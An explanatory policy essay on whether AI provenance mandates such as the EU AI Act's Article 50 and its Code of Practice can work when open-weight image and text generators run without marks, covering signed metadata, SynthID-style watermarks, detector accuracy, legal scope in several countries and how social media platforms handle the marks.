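# Can mandatory AI provenance rules work when some open-weight generators do not comply?

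## What is a provenance mandate, and why do open-weight models put it in doubt?

A provenance mandate is a legal duty to attach machine-readable provenance to AI-generated content, to disclose it to viewers, or both. Provenance is information about where content came from and how it was made or altered. Legislators want these mandates because people struggle to tell generated pictures, voices and video from recordings of real events, which helps fraudsters and propagandists. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan et al., 2026), a Microsoft report, lists laws of this kind in the European Union, China, South Korea and California. These laws differ a good deal in who must comply.

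Such a law is easiest to apply to a hosted generator, which users reach through a company's servers, because the company can mark every output. It is much harder to apply to an open-weight model, which anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. Black Forest Labs, a German company, offers the same image generator in both forms.

The documentation page for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base* gives a sample prompt for a picture of a cat with a "hello world" sign. Someone who sends that prompt to the company's servers can download an image file with a signed record attached, indicating that the company's model produced it. Someone else can download the model and run it on a gaming PC with about 13 GB of graphics memory, using a short script from the page. The script loads the model, passes in the prompt and saves an ordinary PNG file without adding a mark. The two images may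 look identical. The company includes an example watermark in the code it publishes for the model, along with links to a standard for signed records, but the model runs just as well without either.

The page shows about 229,000 downloads in a month. Black Forest Labs announced a successor in October 2026 (*FLUX 3 Image Klein*, 2026), again available both through the company's servers and as a download. In the company's own evaluations, the successor beat the two closed models it was compared with. Some configurations need as little as 8 GB of graphics memory, according to Move the Needle's *Black Forest Labs widens access to AI image generation* (2026). So hardware requirements are falling, and someone who leaves the hosted tools may not have to accept worse pictures.

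### What the different marks can show

The record on the first cat is signed metadata. The main standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The software that makes a file writes a list of statements about it, such as which tool produced it and whether AI was involved. It then computes a cryptographic hash of the content, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statements and hash together with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A successful check shows that the content hasn't changed since it was signed and that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, but not that the picture is true.

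Signed metadata is also easily lost, even when nobody means to remove it. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, downloads, changes of file format, resizing and screenshots among the things that can strip or break it.

A watermark is a signal in the content itself that a matching detector can recognise. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's system for watermarking images. After the generator produces an image, a program called an encoder makes small changes that viewers should not notice, and a paired decoder later looks for them. The signal can also carry a few bits of information, for instance to distinguish one generator from another. By October 2025, Google had used the system to watermark more than ten billion images and video frames.

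The text version of SynthID works by influencing word choice. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment, and the software picks among them partly at random. SynthID uses a secret key and the preceding text to bias these picks, which creates a statistical pattern (Hof, 2026, *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*). The text still reads as ordinary prose, but a detector with the same key can test for the pattern.

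Watermarks tend to survive changes that remove metadata, such as taking a screenshot, but they hold less information, so OpenAI now puts both on images from ChatGPT. A watermark can also carry an identifier that links to a stored copy of the metadata if someone strips it from the file. A determined and skilled person can still remove both, and Young and colleagues expect state actors and organised criminals to succeed.

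A detector, in the strict sense, is a program that looks for a particular mark, and it recognises only marks it has the key for. Hof imagines a hundred companies that run the same open model and watermark its output, each with its own key. A reader with a suspicious paragraph would have to check it with each company, unless they agreed on a shared service. Publishing the keys would not help, because anyone who knows a key can use it to remove the watermark or add it to human writing.

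OpenAI's public checker has the same limit. It accepts images, audio files and PDFs, but it finds signals only in files that OpenAI's own tools have processed and that still carry a signal. When it finds nothing, it gives no verdict on whether the file came from OpenAI. That seems the right design, because a real photograph, an image from another company's generator, and a ChatGPT image that has lost its signals would all produce an empty result.

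People also use "AI detector" for a different kind of program, better called a classifier. It guesses from the content alone whether a machine made it, without looking for a planted signal. It is the only one of these tools that could work on the second cat. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's in-house classifiers reach about 95 per cent accuracy on images and video from known generators, provided nobody has tried to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf image classifiers fell below 70 per cent precision on hard test sets. They worry that people will trust a better classifier more, so its remaining misses will do more harm. Even when a classifier correctly labels something as AI-made, it doesn't identify which generator made it.

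Last, a visible label is a caption, logo or icon that a person can see without any tool. The generator can print it on the picture, or a platform can read the metadata and display the label beside the picture. Labels help honest users make disclosure a habit, but they do little against dishonest users, since a novice can remove a label or paste a false one onto a real photograph.

### Why whoever runs the model decides

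A model's weights are the numbers it has learned in training. A separate program, the inference code, loads them, feeds in the prompt and turns the result into a picture or text. The usual kinds of marking happen in or after that program. Hof compares marking to a setting that whoever runs the model can turn on or off for each prompt. A rule that binds the company releasing a model therefore doesn't determine whether the output is marked when somebody else runs the model.

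Someone other than the developer usually runs an open-weight model. Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta's *Beyond Watermarks* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2024), an early statement of the problem, quotes the observation that removing the watermark from the image generator Stable Diffusion "amounts to commenting out a single line in the source code." Black Forest Labs' *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) acknowledges more broadly that others can deploy an open-weight model without the original developer's oversight, and that the developer cannot withdraw every copy if a flaw turns up after release.

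On a PC, a developer can't easily lock the model inside a program that always marks its output, because the PC's owner is also its administrator. Young and colleagues point out that most operating systems let the administrator replace or modify any program, including the one that writes signed records. Security hardware can stop a signing key from leaving the computer, but it does much less to stop the wrong program from using the key. A home computer can therefore produce AI images with no record, and ordinary photographs with a valid record labeling them synthetic.

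Phones are more promising because Android and iOS can shield a signing program from the phone's owner. But shielding only makes that program's records more trustworthy. A user who has the weights as a file can still run them in another program. This is why there is interest in building a mark into the weights themselves, so that there is no separate step to delete.

Open-weight output can still carry a mark. A company that hosts an open model can watermark everything it serves, no matter who trained the model, because an encoder like SynthID-Image works on finished pictures. Some closed, hosted generators, meanwhile, don't mark their output. The group that matters here is the unmarked fringe, the generators whose output carries no detectable mark. Most of them are open-weight models that users run themselves or that noncompliant hosts run for them. The size of this fringe is hard to estimate.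 Hof tried to count the companies that host open language models, found that two well-known lists overlapped by only about half, and guessed that the total runs to hundreds, not counting private computers.

### How AI content ends up without a mark

Some developers release a model without watermarking code, or run a service that doesn't mark its output, either because no law applies to them or because they ignore the law.

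Sometimes the developer has supplied a mark but the person running the model leaves it out, as with the second cat. This can be unintentional, because someone who copies the script from the documentation page gets an unmarked file without switching anything off.

A mark can also disappear after a generator has complied with the law, through a screenshot, a platform that strips metadata, or deliberate removal. This happens to images from hosted generators too, so a missing mark doesn't prove that an AI image came from an open-weight model. Even a compliant company's marking has gaps, and OpenAI notes that coverage can vary by product, model, export path, file type and date of creation.

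A little arithmetic shows how these losses combine. The marking rate is the share of AI-generated items that still carry a detectable mark when someone checks them. Leaving aside hosts that add a mark of their own, it is roughly

marking rate = *d* × *r* × *s*

where *d* is the share of items from models whose developer supplies a mark, *r* is the share of those for which whoever ran the model left marking on, and *s* is the share of the marked items whose mark survives until the check. With invented figures of 90, 80 and 75 per cent, the marking rate comes to 54 per cent, although no single figure looks alarming. The split matters for policy, since pressure on developers can raise *d* but does nothing for a mark that a social media site strips out.

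The formula also averages over all users. Most people who generate images do not intend to deceive anyone, and those who do have good reason to choose a tool with marking turned off or to remove the mark afterwards. A mandate could therefore raise the overall marking rate to 95 per cent while barely changing the rate among deceptive images, which is presumably the rate legislators care about.

### What partial coverage might do

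One view is that partial coverage isolates bad actors. Most people use the most convenient tools, which are hosted, so most casual deception would carry a mark or never happen. In their Council on Foreign Relations essay, Klyman and DiResta are sceptical of watermarking as a cure, but they grant that it adds friction for the average user and probably reduces the volume of manipulative content. They think it barely deters sophisticated adversaries. For the isolating effect to be large, switching to unmarked tools has to take money or skill, or give worse results. The FLUX example suggests that these barriers are now modest for anyone comfortable with a script, but someone who fakes a receipt on a whim may not be. The remaining deceivers would also have to become easier to spot, and it is less obvious why they would, since an unmarked fake doesn't stand out among unmarked photographs.

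A more pessimistic view is that the mandate only causes displacement, meaning that misuse moves from a covered channel to an uncovered one after enforcement tightens. Open models are available everywhere, whatever one jurisdiction requires, and Young and colleagues state that malicious content from open-source models will not carry these disclosures. If most would-be deceivers switch to such models, the marks will appear mainly on the work of people who had nothing to hide. Both views accept that some deceivers will use unmarked generators. They differ on how many will give up or stay with marked ones, which is a factual question about behaviour.

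Partial marking might also be worse than useless, because it could mislead the public about unmarked content. If people learn that AI content has a label, they may take an unlabelled fake for a real photograph. Klyman and DiResta argue that this gives state propagandists a reason to build generators without watermarks. Alternatively, people may come to distrust anything without a provenance record. Young and colleagues raise the case of a citizen who films an atrocity on a device with no provenance tools. In its own explainer, C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media that lack its credentials, but adds that nobody should judge an item purely on that basis.

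These effects could well occur together. If viewers have learned to read a missing mark as a sign of authenticity, a fake does more damage when its maker has switched to a non-compliant generator. Success with ordinary users might therefore increase what the few who switch can gain. Hof distinguishes between recognising marked content, which is useful however many generators stay out, and drawing a conclusion from a missing mark, which depends on how many take part.

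Tax authorities have long dealt with partial coverage. Employers and banks report much of what people earn, but authorities learn about other income only if the taxpayer declares it or an audit finds it, and most evasion involves this other income. A hosted generator that marks its users' output plays roughly the same role as an employer that reports wages. Tax researchers have measured how people behave with and without this third-party reporting, and how they respond when the range of income it covers changes.

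## Which generators do the laws now in force reach?

Whether an AI company must mark its output depends on whom each law makes responsible, just as employers must report wages because tax law makes them responsible. EU law does not give this duty to a company that only publishes a model's weights.

The EU's rule, Article 50 of the AI Act, puts duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market or puts it into service under its own name, whether for money or free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

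Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated." According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), providers must also give anyone who might come across the content a way to detect the mark. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but Conventus Law (2026) expects regulators to follow them closely. The guidelines exempt spelling correction, translation, light retouching and source code, among other things, but not tools that make realistic pictures from a prompt.

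Deployers have a separate duty to tell their audience when they show a deep fake, meaning generated or altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool, so a hidden watermark from the provider doesn't satisfy this requirement.

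These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The EU had published an amending regulation nine days earlier (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking. That grace period ended the same day an EU ban on "nudification" systems began (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Every generative system in scope must now mark its output, however old the system is. Files generated before 2 August need no mark, so a large stock of lawful unmarked material will stay in circulation.

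A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €20 million could pay at most €600,000. National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office is responsible when the same company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The amending regulation lets the Office inspect premises and impose fines, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It is too early to judge how strictly these bodies will act on missing marks, because providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply.

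### Systems, components and people at home

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to generators released under an open-source licence. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other rules, but the European Commission confirms in paragraph 23 of its guidelines that the transparency duties still apply to them. Someone who publishes a free, open-source image-making app must therefore make sure the app marks its pictures.

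Under the next paragraph, open-source components (software, data, tools and models) fall outside Article 50 unless they are themselves an AI system. Paragraph 27 adds that Article 50 doesn't explicitly apply to general-purpose models, and that the Commission only encourages developers of these and other generative models to build in marking. This follows recital 97 of the Act, which describes a model as an essential part of an AI system that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become one. The most powerful general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, are a partial exception. Their developers have a separate duty to reduce that risk, and marking may be one way to do so where appropriate.

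This line is hard to apply. A bare file of weights is a component, and a packaged program with a prompt box is a system, but developers often publish something in between, such as the FLUX.2 [klein] page with its weights and sample script. The Commission withholds the exemption from components that amount to a system "in part or in whole". That wording doesn't help much, because every component is in some sense part of a system. I suspect regulators would treat weights plus sample code as a component, if only because nearly every open-weight release looks like that. If so, a developer could avoid the marking duty simply by publishing the weights and leaving the app to somebody else.

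A provider outside the EU has the same duties as one inside it if it places its system on the EU market, or if people use the system's output in the EU. According to the Commission, incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised downstream use should not by itself make a foreign provider subject to these duties if it never offered its system in the EU.

The AI Act exempts individuals from the deployer's duties when they use AI in a "purely personal, non-professional activity". Anyone who regularly makes money from an activity is acting professionally, so a monetised video channel doesn't qualify. The scope of the exemption was unsettled until this summer. Under the draft guidelines of May 2026, Conventus Law reported, a person who shared a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise the mayor's policies was not exempt. The European Commission's final text instead includes, among its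 examples of exempt use, individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. This is a considerable concession in a law meant to protect public debate, because an unpaid enthusiast with a large following now has no duty under the Act to label a fake video of a politician. Other laws, such as those on defamation, still apply.

### One model in three places

Suppose a German developer trains an image model and uploads the weights to a public repository without an app. Under the Commission's reading, the developer has released a component, and Article 50 does not require it to mark the model's output. If the developer also runs a website where visitors can prompt the same model, it is the provider of that website's system and must mark every image the site produces.

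If a Spanish company downloads the weights and builds a portrait app on them under its own brand, it becomes the provider of a new system. It has to mark the app's output and supply a detector, even though the weights came with no built-in mark. If the German developer had built in a suitable mark, the Spanish company could have relied on it, but would still be responsible for whether the mark met the legal standard.

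A political consultancy that uses the app to fake a photograph of a minister taking a bribe is a deployer and must visibly label the picture. A pensioner who makes the same picture for amusement has no such duty, but the file still carries the app's hidden marks because the provider must add them for every customer. The provider's duty is most useful here, because it covers people whom the deployer's duty can't.

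Finally, the pensioner's neighbour downloads the weights and runs them on a gaming PC. The developer released only a component, no company hosts the model, and the neighbour is acting privately. On the ordinary reading, nobody has to mark or label the picture, even if the neighbour posts it online.

If the gaming PC were in the consultancy's office, the consultancy would have to add a visible label as the deployer. It might also have to add hidden marks, because the Commission counts a company that develops a generative system in-house and uses it for deep fakes as both provider and deployer. I'm less sure that installing someone else's weights and running a script counts as developing a system.

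The personal-use exemption covers only the duties of deployers, so it may not free the neighbour from every duty. Someone who combines weights and code at home could, on a literal reading, be developing a system and putting it into service for their own use, which would make them a provider with a duty to mark. I doubt any authority will read the law this way. A provider acts under its own name or trademark, which hardly describes a hobbyist, and the Commission's examples of providers are companies and other organisations. An authority would also have no obvious way to find out what the neighbour's PC had produced.

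### How the open-weight rule dropped out of the Code

The independent experts who drafted the EU's Code of Practice tried at one stage to close this gap. The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code, a voluntary document that explains how to comply with Article 50. Signatories can cite the Code when a regulator asks what they have done, while others must show that their own methods are adequate.

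The *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2025) included a measure specifically for open-weight models. Signatories releasing such models "will implement structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training." The mark would then have been part of every downloaded copy and of any app built on the model. Another measure required every signatory that provides generative models, open or closed, to have marking in place before a model reached the market. Under a third, developers whose models others could build on were to supply classifiers, which the draft calls forensic detection mechanisms.

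The second draft, published in March 2026 (European Commission, 2026), dropped the open-weight measure. Under this draft, signatories that provide models "are encouraged" to mark at the model level, and forensic detection has become optional. Signatories must still forbid users from removing marks, but for models under free and open licences they need only alert users to this requirement in the documentation.

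The final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) came out on 10 June. It kept the word "encouraged" and defined it as describing measures that are "not legally required and are purely voluntary". It also softened the notice for open licences. Documentation now has to alert users to a "best practice" that concerns only metadata, instead of the March draft's "requirement", which covered marks in general.

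Another exception suits models that people run themselves. Users can extract a signing key that ships inside downloadable software. The final Code requires signatories to keep their keys confidential except where the setting doesn't allow it, "for example in a local deployment scenario." This exception is realistic, but it means that a signed record from a local program may prove little.

The Code's requirements for hosted systems are still demanding. A signatory's image generator must normally apply both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. Free-form text has no metadata to sign, so it needs only a watermark, and only when the passage is longer than 200 tokens (words or fragments of words). Detectors must be free to use, except that smaller companies may charge for heavy use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, for instance through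 a shared service or a public signal in the file that indicates which detector to use. Freshfields notes that the second draft required a publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video, and that this is now one option among several.

The drafters most likely gave up on requiring a mark in open weights for a legal reason. Article 50 binds providers of systems, and the European Commission says in its questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the Code adds no obligations beyond the Act. A compulsory mark in the weights would have added one. The drafters may also have doubted that the technology was ready, though the final text doesn't give that as a reason.

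### Who has signed

The European Commission's public list (2026) had 266 signatories on 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers, with some signing both. The provider signatories include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, along with Meta, Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which are three of the best-known Western developers of open-weight models.

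None of the large Chinese developers of open-weight models has signed, including Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models), DeepSeek, Tencent, ByteDance and Moonshot. Stability AI (the company behind Stable Diffusion), Nvidia and xAI haven't signed either. Some developers of closed models are also missing, such as the image service Midjourney.

Companies that have not signed the Code are not necessarily breaking the law. Article 50 applies to them in full, but they can comply with it without the Code. The European Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, point by point, and warns that they may receive more requests for information.

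Signing the Code also does little to ensure that downloaded models mark their output. A signatory must mark what its own hosted systems produce, but the Code only encourages it to put a mark in the weights it releases. A developer can choose to sign as a model provider, in which case Bontcheva and colleagues apply the commitments to the model "as appropriate", but the public list doesn't show who has done so. If Alibaba and DeepSeek signed, I would expect better marking on their own apps and little change in what people can run at home.

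### China, California, India and South Korea

Other governments made different choices about which generators their laws cover, although each started from a similar idea of a company that offers a generator to the public.

| Law | Start | Who must mark or label | What the generator must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content | 1 September 2025 | Online services that offer AI generation to the public in mainland China | Visible labels on content that could mislead people, and metadata that identifies the service |
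| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | Businesses that offer generative AI products or services | A notice that output is AI-generated, which must be clear to users when the result is hard to tell from reality |
| India: 2026 amendment to the IT intermediary rules | 20 February 2026 | Intermediaries whose tools let users create realistic synthetic images, audio or video | A prominent label, and permanent metadata or a similar mark where technically feasible |
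| California: AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026, after a postponement | Whoever creates a generator that has over a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in the state | Hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, the option of a visible label, and a free detection tool |

China's measures apply to services, so they appear not to cover a laboratory that uploads weights and runs no public service, much as in the EU. They do cover a company that hosts the same weights for the Chinese public. A service may provide a file without the visible label at a customer's request if it first explains the customer's responsibilities and then keeps a log for at least six months.

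The main difference from the EU is that China's rule on declaring AI-generated content has no exemption for private individuals. Anyone who posts such content online must declare it. The Chinese measures also prohibit maliciously removing or forging a label, or supplying tools for doing so. On paper, China can therefore reach home users when they post. An undeclared picture may still go unnoticed, and much of the work of detecting it falls to the platforms.

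India's rules apply to intermediaries, the term in Indian law for services that handle information on behalf of others. An intermediary that ignores the rules risks losing its legal protection from liability for what users do. That is a serious threat to a company that hosts an image tool, but a person who runs a model on their own involves no intermediary until they upload the result. Neither the Indian rules nor the California Act's marking duties cover text.

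South Korea's law, too, is aimed at businesses. People who only use an AI product, such as video creators, have no labelling duty, even if they use it professionally. This makes the law narrower than the EU's rule for deployers. The maximum fine is 30 million won, and the government announced that it would not impose fines for at least the first year.

California's statute has no equivalent of the EU's distinction between a system and a component. It defines a generative AI system as artificial intelligence that can generate synthetic content, and it binds the person who "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" one. A popular open-weight model could well fit that definition. It is harder to tell whether the model meets the threshold of a million monthly visitors or users. A website can count its visitors, but a developer can't know how many people use a file after they download it, and the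 Act doesn't explain whether the customers of other companies' apps count. The monthly download count for FLUX.2 [klein] therefore doesn't settle whether that model meets the threshold.

The Act also requires a covered developer that licenses its system to bind licensees by contract to keep the system capable of adding the hidden disclosure. If the developer learns that a licensee has disabled this capability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. A developer that breaks these rules is liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

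The clause could work well between two companies with a contract, because the developer knows its licensee and the licensee has a business to lose. It is poorly suited to open weights. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 let anyone modify the software and grant copyright permissions that the developer cannot revoke at will, so a developer above the threshold would probably have to choose a more restrictive licence for future releases. Even then, the developer would seldom learn what an anonymous downloader had changed, and revoking the licence would not stop the downloader's copy from working.

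## How reliable are marks when developers comply?

Even if every company required to mark its output does so, a mark helps only if it is strong enough for a detector to find and survives until someone checks the content. The more often marks from hosted generators fail in either way, the less it matters that open-weight models escape the rules. Text is the hardest medium to mark.

### How SynthID-Text marks a sentence

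In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared the watermarking practices of large AI developers. Of the five Western companies in the comparison, only Google watermarked text. OpenAI had developed a method but held it back, partly because it feared that watermarking could stigmatise non-native English speakers. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that new Claude models would watermark all the text they generate. Its watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the method that Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) published in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*.

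Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model assigns a probability of 50 per cent to "overcast", 25 per cent to "grey" and 25 per cent to "windy". Normally the software would pick one at random in those proportions. SynthID-Text holds a small knockout tournament instead:

1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to get a seed, a number that looks random to anyone without the key.
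2. It uses the seed to give each word a score of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. It draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. Here it might draw "overcast" four times and the other two words twice each.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the word with the higher score for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties. After three rounds one word is left, and the model writes it.

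| Word | Round 1 score | Round 2 score | Round 3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| windy | 0 | 1 | 0 |

With these scores, "grey" wins its matches in the first round but loses them in the second. If the last two candidates are "overcast" and "windy", "overcast" wins. If the preceding four tokens were different, the scores would be too, and "grey" might win. Averaged over many seeds, each word wins exactly as often as the model's probabilities imply, so the tournament doesn't make odd words more likely.

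The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. For each word, it recreates the seed from the four tokens before it, looks up the word's scores, and averages them over the whole passage. The scores for "overcast" average 0.67. Text generated without the key should average about 0.5, because half of all scores are 1. Marked text should average more, because high-scoring words tend to win.

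How much more depends on how much choice the model had. Consider a tournament with a single round, and let *C* be the probability that both candidates are the same word. If they are the same, there is nothing to choose between, and the winner has a score of 1 half the time. If they differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have a 0, which means three-quarters of the time. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, write the result as

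expected score = 1/2 + (1 − *C*)/4

For the weather sentence, *C* is 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25² = 0.375, and the expected score is 0.656. For a line of code where one token has a probability of 98 per cent and another has 2 per cent, *C* rises to 0.961 and the expected score falls to 0.51.

Over 200 tokens, the average for unmarked text typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.035 through chance alone. A passage made up of choices like the weather one would average more than four times that far above 0.5, making it easy to distinguish from unmarked text. The code's average would be indistinguishable from chance variation, and the code would have to be about 250 times as long to give equally strong evidence. Short factual answers have the same problem, because they contain few tokens and often allow only one right word. Dathathri and colleagues generally use 30 rounds, which adds evidence, but each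 round leaves less choice for the next.

### What outsiders can and can't test

In *Watermarks Without Verification*, Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026) ran the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 500 prompts, they generated a marked answer, an unmarked answer, and a second unmarked answer with a different random seed. They used the second unmarked answer to measure how much answers vary without a mark.

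The watermark affected prose no more than changing the seed did. Similarly, in Google's own experiment on about 20 million Gemini responses, Dathathri and colleagues found that users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by no more than 0.02 per cent between watermarked and unwatermarked responses. On 364 programming problems, the watermark did not measurably reduce the share of correct programs with Gemma, but with Llama the share fell from 63.8 to 60.7 per cent. These results only weakly support the fears of worse output that led some Claude users to cancel their subscriptions in August.

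Detection was less impressive. Nemecek and colleagues set the detector to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked text. It caught 39 per cent of marked prose passages at 200 tokens, and between 56 and 59 per cent at 400. On code it did little better than chance. Given one marked and one unmarked program, it would score the marked one higher about 55 per cent of the time with Gemma and 57 per cent with Llama. More than a quarter of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark.

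These figures may understate what Google and Anthropic can do, because the researchers used a simple average and Google also distributes a trained detector. But the best commercial models may be harder to watermark than these two small ones, since larger models tend to put more probability on a single next word. The failure on code matters less under EU law than Nemecek and colleagues suggest. The European Commission's guidelines exempt source code, whereas the paper treats it as subject to the same duty as other output.

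According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, has said that quality suffers only in very short texts. She also said that the drafters discussed the Code's threshold of 200 tokens, roughly 150 words, with major providers. Her point about quality doesn't show that a detector works at that length. In the test by Nemecek and colleagues, most marked passages of 200 tokens escaped detection.

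Editing weakens the signal further. Each token's scores depend on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can spoil five sets of scores. If someone replaces one token in ten at random, Delbianco and colleagues' formula implies that about 59 per cent of the signal remains (0.9⁵). The detector then needs nearly three times as much text for the same confidence. Delbianco and colleagues recommend that detectors report "inconclusive" when the evidence is weak, and Google's released detector already has an "uncertain" result.

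All this evidence concerns the published method. Outsiders can check a few things about Claude, such as whether its text contains hidden characters, and Nemecek and colleagues report that the results match Anthropic's account. But outsiders cannot check how strongly Google or Anthropic applies its watermark, whether the company switches it off when the model has little choice of words, how often the detector errs, or whether all customers share one key. A company that gave each customer a separate key could trace a passage to the customer it came from without adding anything to the text. Anthropic denies that its watermark identifies anyone, but no outside auditor has the access needed to confirm this.

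Anthropic could settle whether the watermark affects output quality by releasing matched outputs with and without it, which would take little effort. It could also disclose its watermark settings. Nemecek and colleagues argue that this would not make the watermark easier to remove.

Coverage has grown quickly. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed text watermarks for 19 models, including older ones and those that customers reach through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. On six older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes sampling settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. The text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, newsrooms and researchers, and to some business customers. Anyone can use Anthropic's *Check if a file was made with Claude*, but this tool reads only signed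 metadata in files, so the public still cannot check text for Claude's watermark.

### How many image generators add marks

The best baseline for images predates the mandate. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators. They made at least two pictures with each, including one deliberate deepfake, and looked for marks in the files, the documentation and any published code.

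The study found machine-readable marks in 19 of the 50 generators (38 per cent), but five of those 19 marked only some of their images. Twelve of the 19 used metadata. Nine generators put a visible label on the picture, but users of five of them could remove it with a setting or a paid plan.

Adoption depended heavily on who ran the generator:

| Type of generator | Number tested | Number with a machine-readable mark |
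|---|---|---|
| Company runs its own model | 10 | 8 |
| App built on another company's hosted model | 15 | 6 |
| Model or app hosted on Hugging Face, a public repository | 10 | 2 |
| App that runs someone else's model under its own brand | 15 | 3 |

None of the five popular open-weight models on Hugging Face marked its images when the researchers used the site's built-in prompt box. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs had published watermarking code for some of their models, but many of the apps built on those models produced images without a detectable watermark. Marks were therefore often missing even when a company hosted the model. The 38 per cent is a share of generators, and some of the largest companies marked their output, so the share of images with a mark was probably higher.

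In September 2026, after the EU's rules began to apply, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, generated 17 images and videos with ten well-known tools. Fifteen of the files (88 per cent) carried machine-readable signals. The other two came from Luma, which added only a visible watermark. The fairer comparison from 2025 is with the ten companies that ran their own models, eight of which already marked their images. The overall 2025 figure of 38 per cent is less comparable because it included the small apps that did worst, which the later sample left out.

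### What social media sites do with the marks

Most people will never run a detector, so they depend on platforms to read the mark and show a label. In October 2025 Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169, about a third. In March 2026 Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 items from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools and again found the labelling inconsistent. YouTube labelled about half the items and Instagram only 14 per cent.

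Platforms can miss marks even when developers comply, partly because companies write and read different signals. Instagram recognised some images from Meta AI that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, traces this to a metadata tag that Meta's tool writes and the other platforms apparently don't read.

The September 2026 test gave better results. Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their 17 files wherever the platform accepted the format and checked for labels a day later:

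| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| All four | 59 | 36 (61%) |

This test used one account on one day, so its ranking of platforms may not hold, but the misses still matter. TikTok labelled neither of the OpenAI files, although both carried signed metadata and a watermark. Even when a platform applies a label, it can be hard to notice, because Instagram and YouTube put some labels in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

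The researchers also downloaded their posts where they could, to see which marks were left. The platforms had stripped most of the original signals, leaving only those that Google's and OpenAI's own verification tools can read. A video saved from one site and posted on another will therefore often lack its signed record, and the second site's label will then depend on whether that site can read the watermark. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label back into the file.

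### False alarms, forgeries and removal

When few texts are marked, a detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of unmarked text can still produce more false flags than correct ones. If a university checked 10,000 essays of 400 tokens each, and 100 of them carried a watermark, it would catch about 57 of the 100 at the detection rates above and wrongly flag about 99 of the other 9,900. Nearly two-thirds of the flagged essays would have no watermark. The university could reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence before flagging an essay, but it would then miss more of the marked ones.

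A correct detection can also mislead, because a watermark shows that a model chose the words, but not whether it supplied the ideas. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy up or translate their own drafts could mark them as AI content. Anthropic replies that light proofreading usually changes too few words for the watermark to be detected, but accepts that a translation carries the watermark because Claude chooses every word.

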